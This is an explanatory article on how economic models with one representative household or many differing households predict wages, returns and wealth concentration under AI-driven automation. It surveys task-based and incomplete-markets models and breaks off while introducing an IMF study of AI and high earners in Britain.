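# Heterogeneous-agent economic models of the transition to advanced AI

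## How does a model with many different people differ from a model with one typical household?

Economic models of the transition to advanced AI use equations or computer simulations to work out what happens to output, wages and wealth as machines take over work that people now do. Many of them greatly simplify the people. In a representative-agent model, total consumption and saving behave as if one household chose them, and that household earns all the wages and owns all the capital. A heterogeneous-agent model tracks households or firms that differ, for example in wealth, skill or return on savings, and solves for wages and interest rates consistent with all their choices. An agent-based model simulates many individuals and firms that follow stated rules, and their interactions produce the aggregate outcome.

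Automation tends to move income from wages to the owners of machines. In a model with one typical household, that household is both worker and owner, so it receives as an owner what it loses in wages. This simplification hides who gains and who loses. Economists can state exactly the conditions under which it also makes forecasts for the whole economy inaccurate.

### Production, factor shares and tasks

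Models usually start with a production function, Y = F(K, L), in which output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, set out the standard assumptions. Doubling both inputs doubles output, and competing firms pay each input its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. Wages and capital income then add up to total output. If output is 100 and workers receive 70, the labour share is 70 percent and the capital share is 30 percent.

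How those shares change as machines accumulate depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms use ε percent more of them relative to labour. Doubling the capital stock with the same workforce multiplies the ratio of capital income to labour income by 2^((ε − 1)/ε). If the capital share starts at 30 percent and ε = 0.5, this doubling reduces the rent on a machine relative to the wage to a quarter of its old level, and the capital share falls to about 18 percent. With ε = 2, the relative rent falls only to about 71 percent of its old level, and the capital share rises to about 38 percent. Economists call capital and labour gross complements in the first case and gross substitutes in the second. At ε = 1, the shares do not change.

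Trammell and Korinek give everyday parallels from consumption. Food and other goods are poor substitutes, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods substitute well for handmade ones, so people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods as these became plentiful. In their later survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), they take capital and labour to be at least weakly gross complements today and study what follows if AI turns them into gross substitutes.

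A single production function explains little about automation itself, so many recent models use a task-based one. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) illustrates this with a smartphone, which requires tasks such as design, chip-making, assembly, quality control and marketing. Firms give each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks are complements, since a phone with a camera and no battery is of little use. Automation means that capital becomes able to do tasks that only people could do before.

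The wage of a group of workers of size ℓ, with its productivity held fixed, is proportional to (y × Γ / ℓ)^(1/λ). Here y is total output, Γ is the group's task share (roughly, the weight in production of the tasks it still performs) and λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Automation raises y and lowers Γ, so a group that loses a tenth of its task share needs output to rise by more than 11 percent for its wage to rise. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that if the model used fixed weights instead of task shares, more productive machines would raise every group's wage. In the task-based model, automation always lowers the labour share and can lower the wages of the workers it displaces. New tasks for people raise the labour share, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the reinstatement effect.

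A task-based model can contain hundreds of kinds of worker and still leave out wealth. In the version Acemoglu and colleagues use, firms make their capital and use it up within the same period, so nobody accumulates wealth.

### When one household can stand for everyone

For a single household to stand for a whole population, everyone's spending must be linear in wealth, with the same slope, a condition that goes back to work by the economist W. M. Gorman in 1953. Maffezzoli (2015), in *Aggregation*, writes it as v_i = a_i(p) + b(p) × w_i, where v_i is the satisfaction that household i can reach at prices p with wealth w_i. Households may differ in the a term, so one family can spend more on heating than another at every level of wealth, but they must all have the same b. Adding up across households gives the sum of the a terms, which does not depend on anyone's wealth, plus b times total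 wealth, so the result is the same no matter who holds the wealth.

Suppose total income is 100, with 70 going to workers and 30 to owners of capital. If everyone saves 20 percent of their income, total saving is 20 however the income is split, even if owners receive all of it.

Now suppose that workers save 10 percent of their income and owners save 50 percent. Total saving is 7 + 15 = 22. If automation moves 20 of income from workers to owners, total saving rises to 5 + 25 = 30. The rise of 8 is the amount moved times the gap between the saving rates, 20 × (0.5 − 0.1). In a model with one household that saves 22 percent, total saving would stay at 22. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages do save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital.

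The same logic holds for households that plan ahead. The textbook chapter *Inequality*, by Krusell and Ríos-Rull, describes an economy of families that last forever, are equally patient and face no risk, but start with different wealth and earning power. In the long run the interest rate settles at the level where no family wants to build up or run down its wealth, and this fixes the total capital stock. Each family consumes its wage plus the net interest on its wealth. An extra unit of wealth therefore raises consumption by the interest rate for rich and poor alike, which is Gorman's common slope. Any distribution of wealth, however unequal, then lasts forever, and total capital is the same under every distribution.

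Small changes to the assumptions overturn this result. If one family is slightly more patient than the rest, or earns a permanently higher return, it ends up owning all the capital while the others' consumption shrinks towards zero. A tax on capital income leads instead to full equality if its rate rises steeply enough with wealth.

Aggregation can also hold within groups but fail between them. In *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026), the households within each of three groups choose their investments in proportion to their wealth. A group with perfectly equal wealth therefore has the same effect on the economy as a very unequal one, provided that both own the same total and are equally willing to take risks. Cherchye, Crawford and De Rock tested whether a small number of representative agents could describe a panel of Spanish households and found strong evidence that they could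 not.

### How economists measure the differences

The Gini coefficient measures inequality using a curve that plots the share of all wealth owned by the poorest x percent of people. With perfect equality, the curve is a straight diagonal. The coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the actual curve, divided by the area of the triangle under the diagonal. It is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Krusell and Ríos-Rull report a Gini coefficient of 0.83 for the net worth of American households in 2022, compared with about 0.68 for their labour income.

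A single number such as the Gini coefficient cannot describe a whole distribution, so economists also report top shares. Suppose the poorest 90 percent own 30 percent of the wealth in one society, and the poorest 70 percent own 10 percent in another, with equal holdings inside each group. Both societies have a Gini coefficient of 0.6, but the richest 1 percent own 7 percent of the wealth in the first and 3 percent in the second. In the United States, the richest 1 percent of households owned 35.1 percent of household wealth in 2022.

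The largest fortunes tend to follow a Pareto tail, in which the number of fortunes above a given size falls as a power of that size. *Skewed Wealth Distributions* (Benhabib and Bisin, 2019) gives the fraction of people with more than x as (x_min/x)^α, where x_min is the smallest fortune in the tail. A lower α means a thicker tail and more concentration. If α is 3, only one in eight of the people above any threshold have more than twice that amount, and the top 1 percent own under 5 percent of the total. If α is 1.5, more than a third do, and the top 1 percent own over 21 percent.

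The marginal propensity to consume, or MPC, is the fraction of an extra unit of income that a household spends. In the saving example, the workers had an MPC of 0.9 and the owners 0.5. A far-sighted household with ample savings spends roughly the interest on a one-off windfall, while a household that has hit its borrowing limit spends all of it. Wealth predicts MPC imperfectly, because some fairly wealthy people have their money tied up in a house or a pension and spend extra cash as quickly as the poor do.

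### The families of model

Economists have built several families of models with more than one kind of household. The simplest omit most of the detail so that economists can solve the equations by hand.

| Family | What it tracks | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | Workers and owners of capital, each as one block | Differences within a class and movement between classes |
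| Overlapping generations | People of different ages, who save while they work and spend in retirement | In the simplest form, bequests and gaps between people of the same age |
| Incomplete markets (Bewley, Huggett, Aiyagari) | Every household's savings and earnings, when nobody can insure against a fall in pay | In the standard form, differences in returns and patience, and shortfalls in demand |
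| Random growth of fortunes | Next year's wealth as this year's wealth times a random factor, plus random income | The reasons people save, and the effect of their saving on wages and interest rates |
| HANK (heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian) | An incomplete-markets population in an economy where prices adjust slowly, so that spending can move output | In many versions, large long-run changes, since they study small shocks around a steady state |
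| Agent-based simulation | Individuals and firms, one transaction at a time | In most cases, careful planning for the future, and any guarantee that supply meets demand |

Incomplete-markets models are the standard tool for studying the whole distribution of wealth. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026), Huggett's 1993 version has a single safe asset and no production, and Aiyagari's 1994 version adds firms and capital. Households in these models save to protect themselves against bad luck. Rich households already have enough savings for this and let their wealth run down, so the models produce too few large fortunes. In a standard calibration by Krusell and Ríos-Rull, the richest 1 percent own only 9 percent of all wealth.

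*An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (Stachurski and Toda, 2018) proves that the top tail of wealth can be no thicker than the top tail of income in any model where people live forever, save only in a riskless asset and have constant patience. In reality, wealth has the thicker tail. Relaxing any one of the three assumptions can produce a Pareto tail, and in random-growth models the natural way is to make returns on savings random.

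Models that fit the same Gini coefficient for wealth can still give different predictions of how much people would spend out of a transfer. Krusell and Ríos-Rull adjust the basic model in three separate ways, each time to reach a Gini coefficient of 0.8. The top 1 percent own over 40 percent of the wealth in the version with rare, enormous salaries, around 30 percent in the version with random differences in returns, and 19 percent in the version with random differences in patience. The average marginal propensity to consume rises from 0.17 to 0.29 in the version with differences in patience, and hardly changes in the other two.

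### Two directions of influence

Any of these models raises two separate questions about inequality. The first is whether economic changes such as automation alter the distribution of wealth, for example by making the rich richer relative to everyone else. The second is whether that distribution affects the economy, so that output, wages or interest rates would differ if the same total wealth were held by different people.

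Critics of representative-agent models often fail to separate how the economy affects inequality from how inequality affects the economy. *New economic windows on income and wealth* (2016) argues that representative-agent models can address neither the effect of redistribution on inequality nor the effect of inequality on the economy. It proposes treating the economy as a complex system of many interacting agents, an approach close to agent-based modelling. The claim about redistribution is too strong. Caselli and Ventura (2000), in *A representative consumer theory of distribution*, show that a growth model can satisfy the conditions for a representative consumer and still generate a wide range of changes in who owns and earns what. The modeller solves for the totals first and then works out each person's share, which is possible because the distribution does not affect the totals.

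Differences between households can affect the economy as a whole only if Gorman's condition fails, and sometimes not even then. Krusell and Ríos-Rull simulate a 1 percent improvement in productivity. Consumption at first rises by 0.3 percent in their basic economy, and by over 1.1 percent when many households cannot draw on their savings and so have high marginal propensities to consume (MPCs). Output rises by the same 1 percent in both cases because investment falls, offsetting the extra consumption. The difference in MPCs changes output only when they add a channel through which spending itself raises production.

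In the best-known result on this point, Krusell and Smith (1998) added economy-wide shocks to the Aiyagari model and found that households could forecast wages and interest rates almost as well from average wealth as from the entire distribution, which in principle they need to know. A forecasting rule that used only the average explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in future capital. Households' saving rules were close to straight lines with a common slope, except among the poorest, who own little of the capital, so Gorman's condition almost held. Scheidegger warns against generalizing from this result. It comes from an economy with one asset, moderate income risk and modest gaps in wealth, and forecasts typically need more than the average when there are several assets, large differences in MPCs or many households at their borrowing limit.

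## What do models with one typical household predict about advanced AI?

Many of the best-known models of advanced AI leave out differences in wealth, so who owns the capital doesn't affect wages, interest rates or output. Their predictions still range from wages that rise forever to wages that collapse, mostly because they make different assumptions about how quickly people add machines when machines become more profitable and whether some tasks will always need a person.

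### The saving condition

In the standard growth model, one household decides each year how much to consume and how much to save. Its impatience, ρ, is the yearly rate at which it discounts future satisfaction. σ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as the household consumes more. When the household consumes c, one more unit is worth c^(−σ) to it.

If the household gives up one unit of consumption this year and invests it at a return r, it receives 1 + r units next year. Under the best possible plan, this exchange leaves it neither better nor worse off:

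c₁^(−σ) = c₂^(−σ) × (1 + r) / (1 + ρ)

Here c₁ and c₂ are consumption this year and next year. If consumption grows at the rate g, the equation becomes 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ. For small rates this is approximately

r = ρ + σg

With ρ = 2 percent, σ = 2 and growth of 1.5 percent, the return is 5 percent. Suppose automation makes machines more useful and lifts the return to 7 percent. The household then saves more, and the capital stock grows. Each additional machine adds less to output than the one before, so the return falls back to 5 percent. In the long run, the household will hold any amount of capital at that return, so economists call the supply of capital perfectly elastic. Automation can permanently raise the return only by raising growth. If growth rose to 5 percent, the return would be 12 percent, because people who expect to be much richer need a larger reward for postponing consumption.

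### Why the average wage should rise

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) shows that, under the saving condition, new technology raises the average wage if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as the data suggest they do. The paper also finds that new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers.

Suppose firms just broke even before a new invention and can still use the old technology after it. The yearly cost of a machine is its price times the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which it wears out. If saving returns the interest rate to its old level and machines are no more expensive, this cost has not risen. A lower average wage would then make the old technology profitable, and competing firms would bid for workers until the wage recovered. If machines have become cheaper, the average wage must end up higher than before. Some groups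 of workers can still lose.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) express the same logic as an accounting rule in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic. The percentage gain in productivity equals the labour share times the percentage rise in the wage, plus the capital share times the percentage rise in the rent on capital. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI raises productivity by about 3 percent. If everyone were in work and the rent were unchanged, the average wage would be 5.5 percent higher than without AI. If the rent rose by 4.6 percent, the average wage would be only 1.9 percent higher.

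The argument assumes competition, constant returns to scale and no scarce input besides labour. If land were scarce, for example, landowners could take the gains. Most importantly, the argument assumes that the return on capital comes back down. If households supply more capital only at a higher return, or if growth is permanently faster, the return stays higher and the average wage can fall.

### The race between automation and capital

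Models of very advanced AI often build on a production function from Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Machines do a fraction β of all tasks and people do the rest. If each group of tasks shares its input equally, every automated task gets K/β of capital and every other task gets L/(1 − β) of labour. With λ as the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is

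Y = [β(K/β)^((λ−1)/λ) + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^((λ−1)/λ)]^(λ/(λ−1))

Automation therefore spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. The economists Bond and Kremens have since added households to this technology.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a similar structure to study artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, for instance by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity frontier that rises exponentially.

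The table shows their model's results for one worker, with λ = 0.5 and machines exactly as productive as a person in any task the machines can do.

| Share of tasks automated | Machines | Output | Wage | Rent per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| 55% | 4 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 4 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 16 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 16 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

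With four machines and one worker, automation first raises the wage, because the worker concentrates on the tasks that hold back output. By the time machines can do 80 percent of tasks, there is as much machinery per automated task as labour per remaining task, and the wage has fallen to the rent on a machine. Adding twelve machines makes labour scarce again and raises the wage to 6.25. But once machines can do every task, the wage equals the rent on one machine, however many machines there are.

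Wages stay high only if capital keeps pace with automation. The wage exceeds the rent on a machine only while the number of machines per worker is above β/(1 − β), where β is the share of tasks automated, so each halving of the share left to people requires about twice as many machines. If task complexity has a thick Pareto tail, the share left to people shrinks by a steady percentage each year. Capital can grow steadily enough to match this, and wages may rise forever. With a thin tail, the share shrinks ever faster, and wages eventually collapse because capital can grow only so fast. If there is a most complex task, machines can do it within finite time, and wages collapse no matter how much the household saves.

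Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", which assumes a thick tail of hard tasks, output and wages grow about as fast as they have in rich countries over the past century. Two AGI scenarios reach full automation after 20 years and 5 years, the range AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Growth is about ten times faster than in business as usual, especially in the five-year case, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large batch of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover and rise with output once enough capital has accumulated.

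The saving condition reconciles these collapses with Caselli and Manning. Under full automation, an extra machine adds the same amount to output no matter how many already exist, so further saving cannot push the return down. Instead, growth rises until ρ + σg equals the new return. Capital stays expensive permanently, so the argument that the average wage is protected no longer applies.

Some of the paper's extensions change the outlook for wages without adding wealth inequality to the model. Fixed resources such as minerals slow growth and make the fall in wages worse. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, can keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible. Slowing automation can also help workers, but the economy gives up a growing fraction of its output.

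### Wages after machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages settle when computing power, or compute, becomes abundant. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must keep expanding for growth to continue, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and advancing science, while supplementary work might include hospitality, crafts or live performance. He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work.

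A worker in a bottleneck task then earns the value of the compute needed to replace them, so someone whose work would take 100 units of compute to replace earns 100 times the price of a unit. Supplementary work pays less than its replacement would cost, since firms would otherwise automate it. Wages stay positive but stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second. If machines need as much computation as a human brain to do the same work, everyone now alive supplies the equivalent of at most about 10^28 operations per second, and their share of income could be no more than roughly one part in 10^26. At his figure for current capacity, 10^21 operations per second, workers could still receive nearly all income under the same formula. The collapse of the labour share therefore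 depends on an enormous expansion of compute after AGI arrives.

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could always withdraw from the new economy and produce as they did before, so they must earn at least as much by staying. The pre-AGI economy in this comparison uses no compute, and workers who withdraw need no other scarce input. In the table above, a worker with no machines would earn 1, which is also the wage after full automation. Restrepo's result is therefore consistent with a fall in the wage from 6.25 to 1.

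The path to this end point depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, although particular skills lose value for a time. If compute is plentiful and AI software is the constraint, firms automate each task as soon as they can. Workers whose skills remain scarce then earn large premiums, which vanish suddenly when AI can do the last of their tasks.

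### How fast output grows

In Restrepo's model, the economy grows at the same rate as compute once production no longer needs people. If AI also does the science, growth is higher by a factor of 1 + 1/θ, where θ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With compute growing at 20 percent a year and θ = 2, output would grow at 30 percent. In other models, some output goes into more machines and research, which can make growth explosive. Aghion, Jones and Jones find that this can happen if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks that still need people can limit growth.

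Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify that restraint, which they call weak links, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If AI made tasks that account for a share s of costs infinitely productive, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(λ/(1 − λ)). Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent with λ = 0.5. Cognitive labour makes up a third of the economy by their estimate, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 20 percent with λ = 0.3, the value they prefer, and by 50 percent with λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.75, output would more than triple. The weak-links result therefore depends on λ, and published estimates of it range from below one to above one, according to Korinek and colleagues.

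Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving at their past pace across American private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches about 6 percent in 2030 and nearly 10 percent in 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes more generally that growth accelerates only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

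The historical evidence behind these simulations is fragile. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades, a step they call heroic. They also fix investment at 20 percent of output, so households in the model don't save a larger share when returns rise. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that automation will come sooner than the simulations assume. He puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040, higher than in the March 2026 version of the paper, but expects at least 30 percent.

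Jones and Tonetti place GATE, a 2025 model and scenario explorer from the research group Epoch AI, among the works that raise the possibility of explosive growth. Korinek and colleagues use it as a benchmark for their most extreme scenario.

### Anthropic's scenarios with two groups of workers

Korinek and colleagues cover a shorter period, to 2030, and divide the workforce into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62 percent of American workers. In the model, AI can do some tasks in these occupations but none in the others, such as construction and care work. The user chooses how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves on each task, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new tasks appear. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their three scenarios.

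| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth of output per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
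| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Unemployment rises because wages in cognitive occupations adjust slowly and because people struggle to change occupation. In the extreme scenario, if these wages adjusted immediately, they would fall by 42 percent, and unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6 percent instead of 17.9 percent.

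The results depend heavily on how much the supply of capital responds to the rent on capital. In the main version, a 1 percent rise in the rent increases the supply by 3 percent. If it increased the supply by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI. With a perfectly elastic supply, the average wage would be 30.1 percent higher.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they have not linked the return on capital to growth, and that doing so could raise the return substantially. In their extreme scenario, the net return rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. Under the saving condition, it would be near 20 percent if σ = 1 and consumption grew as fast as output.

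The model departs from a single household only in the labour market, where workers differ in which of the two groups they belong to and whether they have a job. Everyone employed in a group earns the same wage, so a former office worker who finds a job in construction immediately earns what other construction workers do. Nobody in the model decides how much to save, and no household owns a particular amount of capital. The model also leaves out the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so reduce other firms' sales.

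In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, so owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain in output. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of output would restore the income of cognitive workers and leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead. They cannot say how many cognitive workers would need the transfer, because some own shares in the companies that gain.

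### What a single household leaves out

A model with one household has no distribution of wealth. In a model with many equally patient households that earn the same return, any initial distribution persists, as in Krusell and Ríos-Rull's economy, so the model cannot explain how that distribution arose.

The typical household's income can rise while many households' incomes fall. In the example from the earlier table, with 16 machines per worker, the typical household's income rises from 12.5 to 17 when automation goes from 80 to 100 percent. If half the households own 31 machines each and the other half own one each, income rises from about 18.4 to 32 for each household in the first group and falls from about 6.6 to 2 for each household in the second. Total output, the wage and the rent are the same as if every household owned 16 machines.

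Modellers can add differences in skill, and therefore in wages, but it still does not matter to the economy who owns the machines or the compute. In an extension by Korinek and Suh, a shrinking fraction of superstar workers earns ever-higher wages while most people's labour loses its value. Restrepo allows for any number of skills.

The defence of these models is that many questions do not depend on who owns what. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for software needs only software's share of costs and the value of λ, so a reader who disagrees with either number can change it and recalculate. The estimate would be the same if one person owned every software company. Krusell and Smith's finding that average wealth predicts interest rates almost perfectly also suggests that, in some economies, modelling differences between households would add little to a forecast of total output.

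That defence is weaker for wages. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the change in the average wage ranges from a 9 percent loss to a 30 percent gain, depending on how much capital people supply. That supply can depend on who receives the extra income and how much of it they save.

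## What happens to wages and fortunes when automation raises the return on wealth?

In models with one representative household, automation raises the return on capital only until extra saving brings it back down, and workers then receive the productivity gain. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) instead assumes that families sometimes lose their fortunes. Savers as a whole then hold more capital only if the return stays permanently higher. The higher return reduces workers' share of the productivity gain and makes the largest fortunes grow faster.

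### Fortunes that do not last

Households in the model differ in skill, and each skill has its own set of tasks. Machines can do a fraction α_z of skill z's tasks, and automation raises these fractions. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so the capital share α is the average of the α_z, weighted by how much each skill's tasks matter in production. For a group of fixed size, the wage is proportional to (1 − α_z) × Y, so, as in other task-based models, it falls if the group's loss of tasks outweighs the growth of output.

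Each year a household also faces a probability p of losing all its savings and being left with only its wage. Moll and colleagues call this a dissipation shock and set p at 4.5 percent, so a fortune lasts 22 years on average. The shock can represent an heir spending an inheritance or a business failing, and it has the same effect on the economy as newborns starting life without wealth.

Between shocks, households follow the saving condition, and their consumption grows at the rate (r − ρ)/σ. Here ρ includes the risk of a shock as well as ordinary impatience. A household's effective wealth, which is its savings plus the present value of its future wages, grows at the same rate. For the whole economy effective wealth is K + W/r, where K is total capital and W is total wages. Saving therefore adds (r − ρ)/σ × (K + W/r) to the capital stock each year, while shocks remove pK. The capital stock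 is constant when these are equal:

((r − ρ)/σ) × (K + W/r) = pK

Multiplying both sides by σr and dividing by total income, rK + W, gives

r − ρ = pσ × rK/(rK + W) = pσα_net

The left side is the return gap, which is the return on wealth minus the return at which a household would keep its wealth constant. On the right, α_net is the net capital share, the fraction of income that goes to capital after subtracting depreciation.

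The equation holds because all capital is originally saved from wages. Every household has at some point owned nothing, so the return must exceed ρ for households to build up savings. The more capital the economy uses relative to labour, the faster households must accumulate it, and the higher the return must be. If p is zero, the gap between the return and ρ disappears and the model again behaves like one with a single household.

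### Why the average wage can stagnate

Moll and colleagues illustrate this with the United States, where the capital share before depreciation rose from 34.5 percent in 1980 to about 43 percent in 2014. If automation caused the whole rise, their figures imply that the net capital share rises from about 23 to 30 percent. With σ = 2, pσ is 9 percent, so the return gap widens from 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points. The return on wealth rises permanently from 6.5 to 7.2 percent.

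Part of the demand for capital therefore raises its price instead of its quantity. The ratio of capital to output rises by 15 percent, compared with 25 percent if one household did all the saving. Output still grows by 11 percent, but the average wage is 3 percent lower in 2020 than it would have been without the automation, and 1 percent lower in the long run.

The accounting rule from the previous section shows how a small rise in the return can keep wages from growing. In the example, automating a task cuts its cost by 30 percent but raises productivity across the economy by only 2.5 percent. If the return fell back to its starting level of 6.5 percent, workers would receive the whole gain and the average wage would rise by 3.8 percent. At the start, firms pay 11.5 percent a year for capital, which is the 6.5 percent return plus 5 percent depreciation. If that cost rose by about 0.8 percentage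 points, it would use up the entire productivity gain, leaving the average wage unchanged.

Moll and colleagues prove that, for any given automation, the average wage falls if p, the rate at which fortunes disappear, is above a certain threshold and rises if p is below it. The value they choose for p makes the supply of capital fairly responsive to the return on wealth, so a rise of one percentage point in the return eventually increases the supply by about half. They describe this as conservative, since much of the evidence suggests a weaker response.

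Wages depend just as much on the size of the productivity gain. In the model, the return depends on the capital share, not on how much automation lowers production costs. A technology that raised the capital share by the same amount, but productivity by 5 percent instead of 2.5, would produce the same return and an average wage about 3 percent higher than before. The model therefore predicts stagnant wages when automation displaces many workers but saves little money, and advanced AI may not fit that description.

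### How the return shapes the largest fortunes

The same shocks produce a Pareto tail. The fraction of households that have gone at least t years without a shock is e^(−pt). Over those years their effective wealth has grown by a factor of e^(mt), where m = (r − ρ)/σ. To have more than X times its starting wealth, a household must have avoided a shock for more than ln(X)/m years, and the fraction that has done so is

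X^(−p/m)

This is a Pareto distribution with exponent ζ = p/m. Its inverse, which is larger when wealth is more concentrated, is

1/ζ = m/p = (r − ρ)/(pσ) = α_net

The last step uses the return-gap equation. In this model, the net capital share also measures inequality at the top.

About one household in 90 goes a century without a shock. Over that century, its effective wealth grows to 2.8 times its starting value at the 1980 return and 3.9 times at the higher return. Most households don't benefit from the higher return for long enough to become rich.

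In Moll and colleagues' model, most of the increase in inequality comes from wealth ownership becoming more concentrated. The more familiar argument is that a higher capital share raises inequality because capital income is more unequal than wages. They calculate that if ownership stayed as concentrated as it was in 1980, each extra percentage point of net capital share would raise the top 1 percent's income share by only 0.07 percentage points. The top 1 percent's income share rose from 10 to 20 percent between 1980 and 2012.

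The basic model still produces far too little inequality. When incomes follow an exact Pareto distribution, the top 1 percent receive a share of 0.01^(1 − x), where x is the inverse of the Pareto exponent. With x at 0.23, they would receive about 3 percent of all income, far less than they did in 1980. The measured x for American incomes was about 0.54 in 1980 and 0.7 in 2007.

### Risky capital, safe bonds and the United States since 1980

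To match these figures, Moll and colleagues add a second asset. Only 6.6 percent of households, the investors, can own risky business capital. Everyone else can own only safe bonds, which are in effect loans to the investors. Each investor's return varies from year to year, and an investor who has many good years in a row can quickly build a large fortune. The model also adds growth at rate g, so the return gap becomes r_W − ρ − σg, where r_W is the return on investors' wealth.

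The return on wealth can rise while safe interest rates fall. Investors in the model own about $1.30 of business capital for every dollar of their own wealth and borrow the other 30 cents. If capital earns 7 percent and bonds pay 3 percent, investors earn 8.2 percent on their wealth (1.3 × 7 − 0.3 × 3). If the bond rate falls to 1 percent and capital still earns 7 percent, they earn 8.8 percent.

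This helps reconcile the theory with the 3-percentage-point fall in the return on safe American assets between 1960 and 2020. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth nevertheless rose by 0.5 to 2 points after 1980, and that the return gap widened by 1.5 to 3.5 points. Slower growth accounts for much of the wider gap. Trend growth fell by about 1.2 points, which would have lowered returns by 2.4 points in a model with one household and σ = 2.

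Moll and colleagues simulate the automation of routine jobs from 1980 to 2014. They set the share of investors and the riskiness of capital so that x starts at its measured value of 0.54. In the simulation, the return gap widens from 4 to 5.2 percentage points and x rises to 0.65. For an exact Pareto distribution, this would raise the top 1 percent's share from about 12 to 20 percent. Faster accumulation raises x to 0.63, and the rest of the increase comes from investors putting more of their money into risky capital. The simulated rise in x is about 75 percent of the measured increase according to the paper's introduction, and roughly 70 percent according to its results section.

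In Moll and colleagues' model, automation lowers wages by 10 percent at the 25th percentile of the wage distribution and raises them by 7 percent at the 95th. Total income falls by 5 to 10 percent in the bottom half of the income distribution and rises by 55 percent for the top 0.1 percent. With the same automation and the same starting distribution, but an economy that behaves like a single household, everyone's income rises by 10 to 18 percent.

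These results show how much inequality automation could have caused if it were the only reason the labour share fell. Higher profit margins or lower taxes on capital would have the same effect on top fortunes if they raised capital's after-tax share of income by the same amount. As in the model, American tax and income data show stagnant incomes in the bottom half and rapid growth at the top, but wages contributed more to the growth at the top than they do in the model. Capital income accounts for 30 to 70 percent of that growth, depending on the data.

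Inequality also rises much more slowly in the model than it did in the United States, because fortunes take many years without a shock to become large. The model would match the US pace only if some households earned persistently higher returns than others.

Moll and colleagues write that in their model "macro matters for inequality, but inequality does not matter for macro." In the basic version, every household consumes the same fraction of its effective wealth, so moving savings from rich to poor would leave wages and the return unchanged. The average wage stagnates because fortunes disappear, which makes capital harder to accumulate. The concentration of wealth has no separate effect on the wage. They see this as a drawback of keeping the model simple enough to solve by hand. In a 2019 model by Ludwig Straub, people with higher lifetime incomes save a larger fraction of their income.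 Automation that favoured these people would increase the supply of savings as well as the demand for capital, so the return would rise by less.

### AI and high earners in Britain

Routine automation mainly displaced low- and middle-wage workers. In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) use the same model to study what happens if AI mainly displaces high-wage workers.

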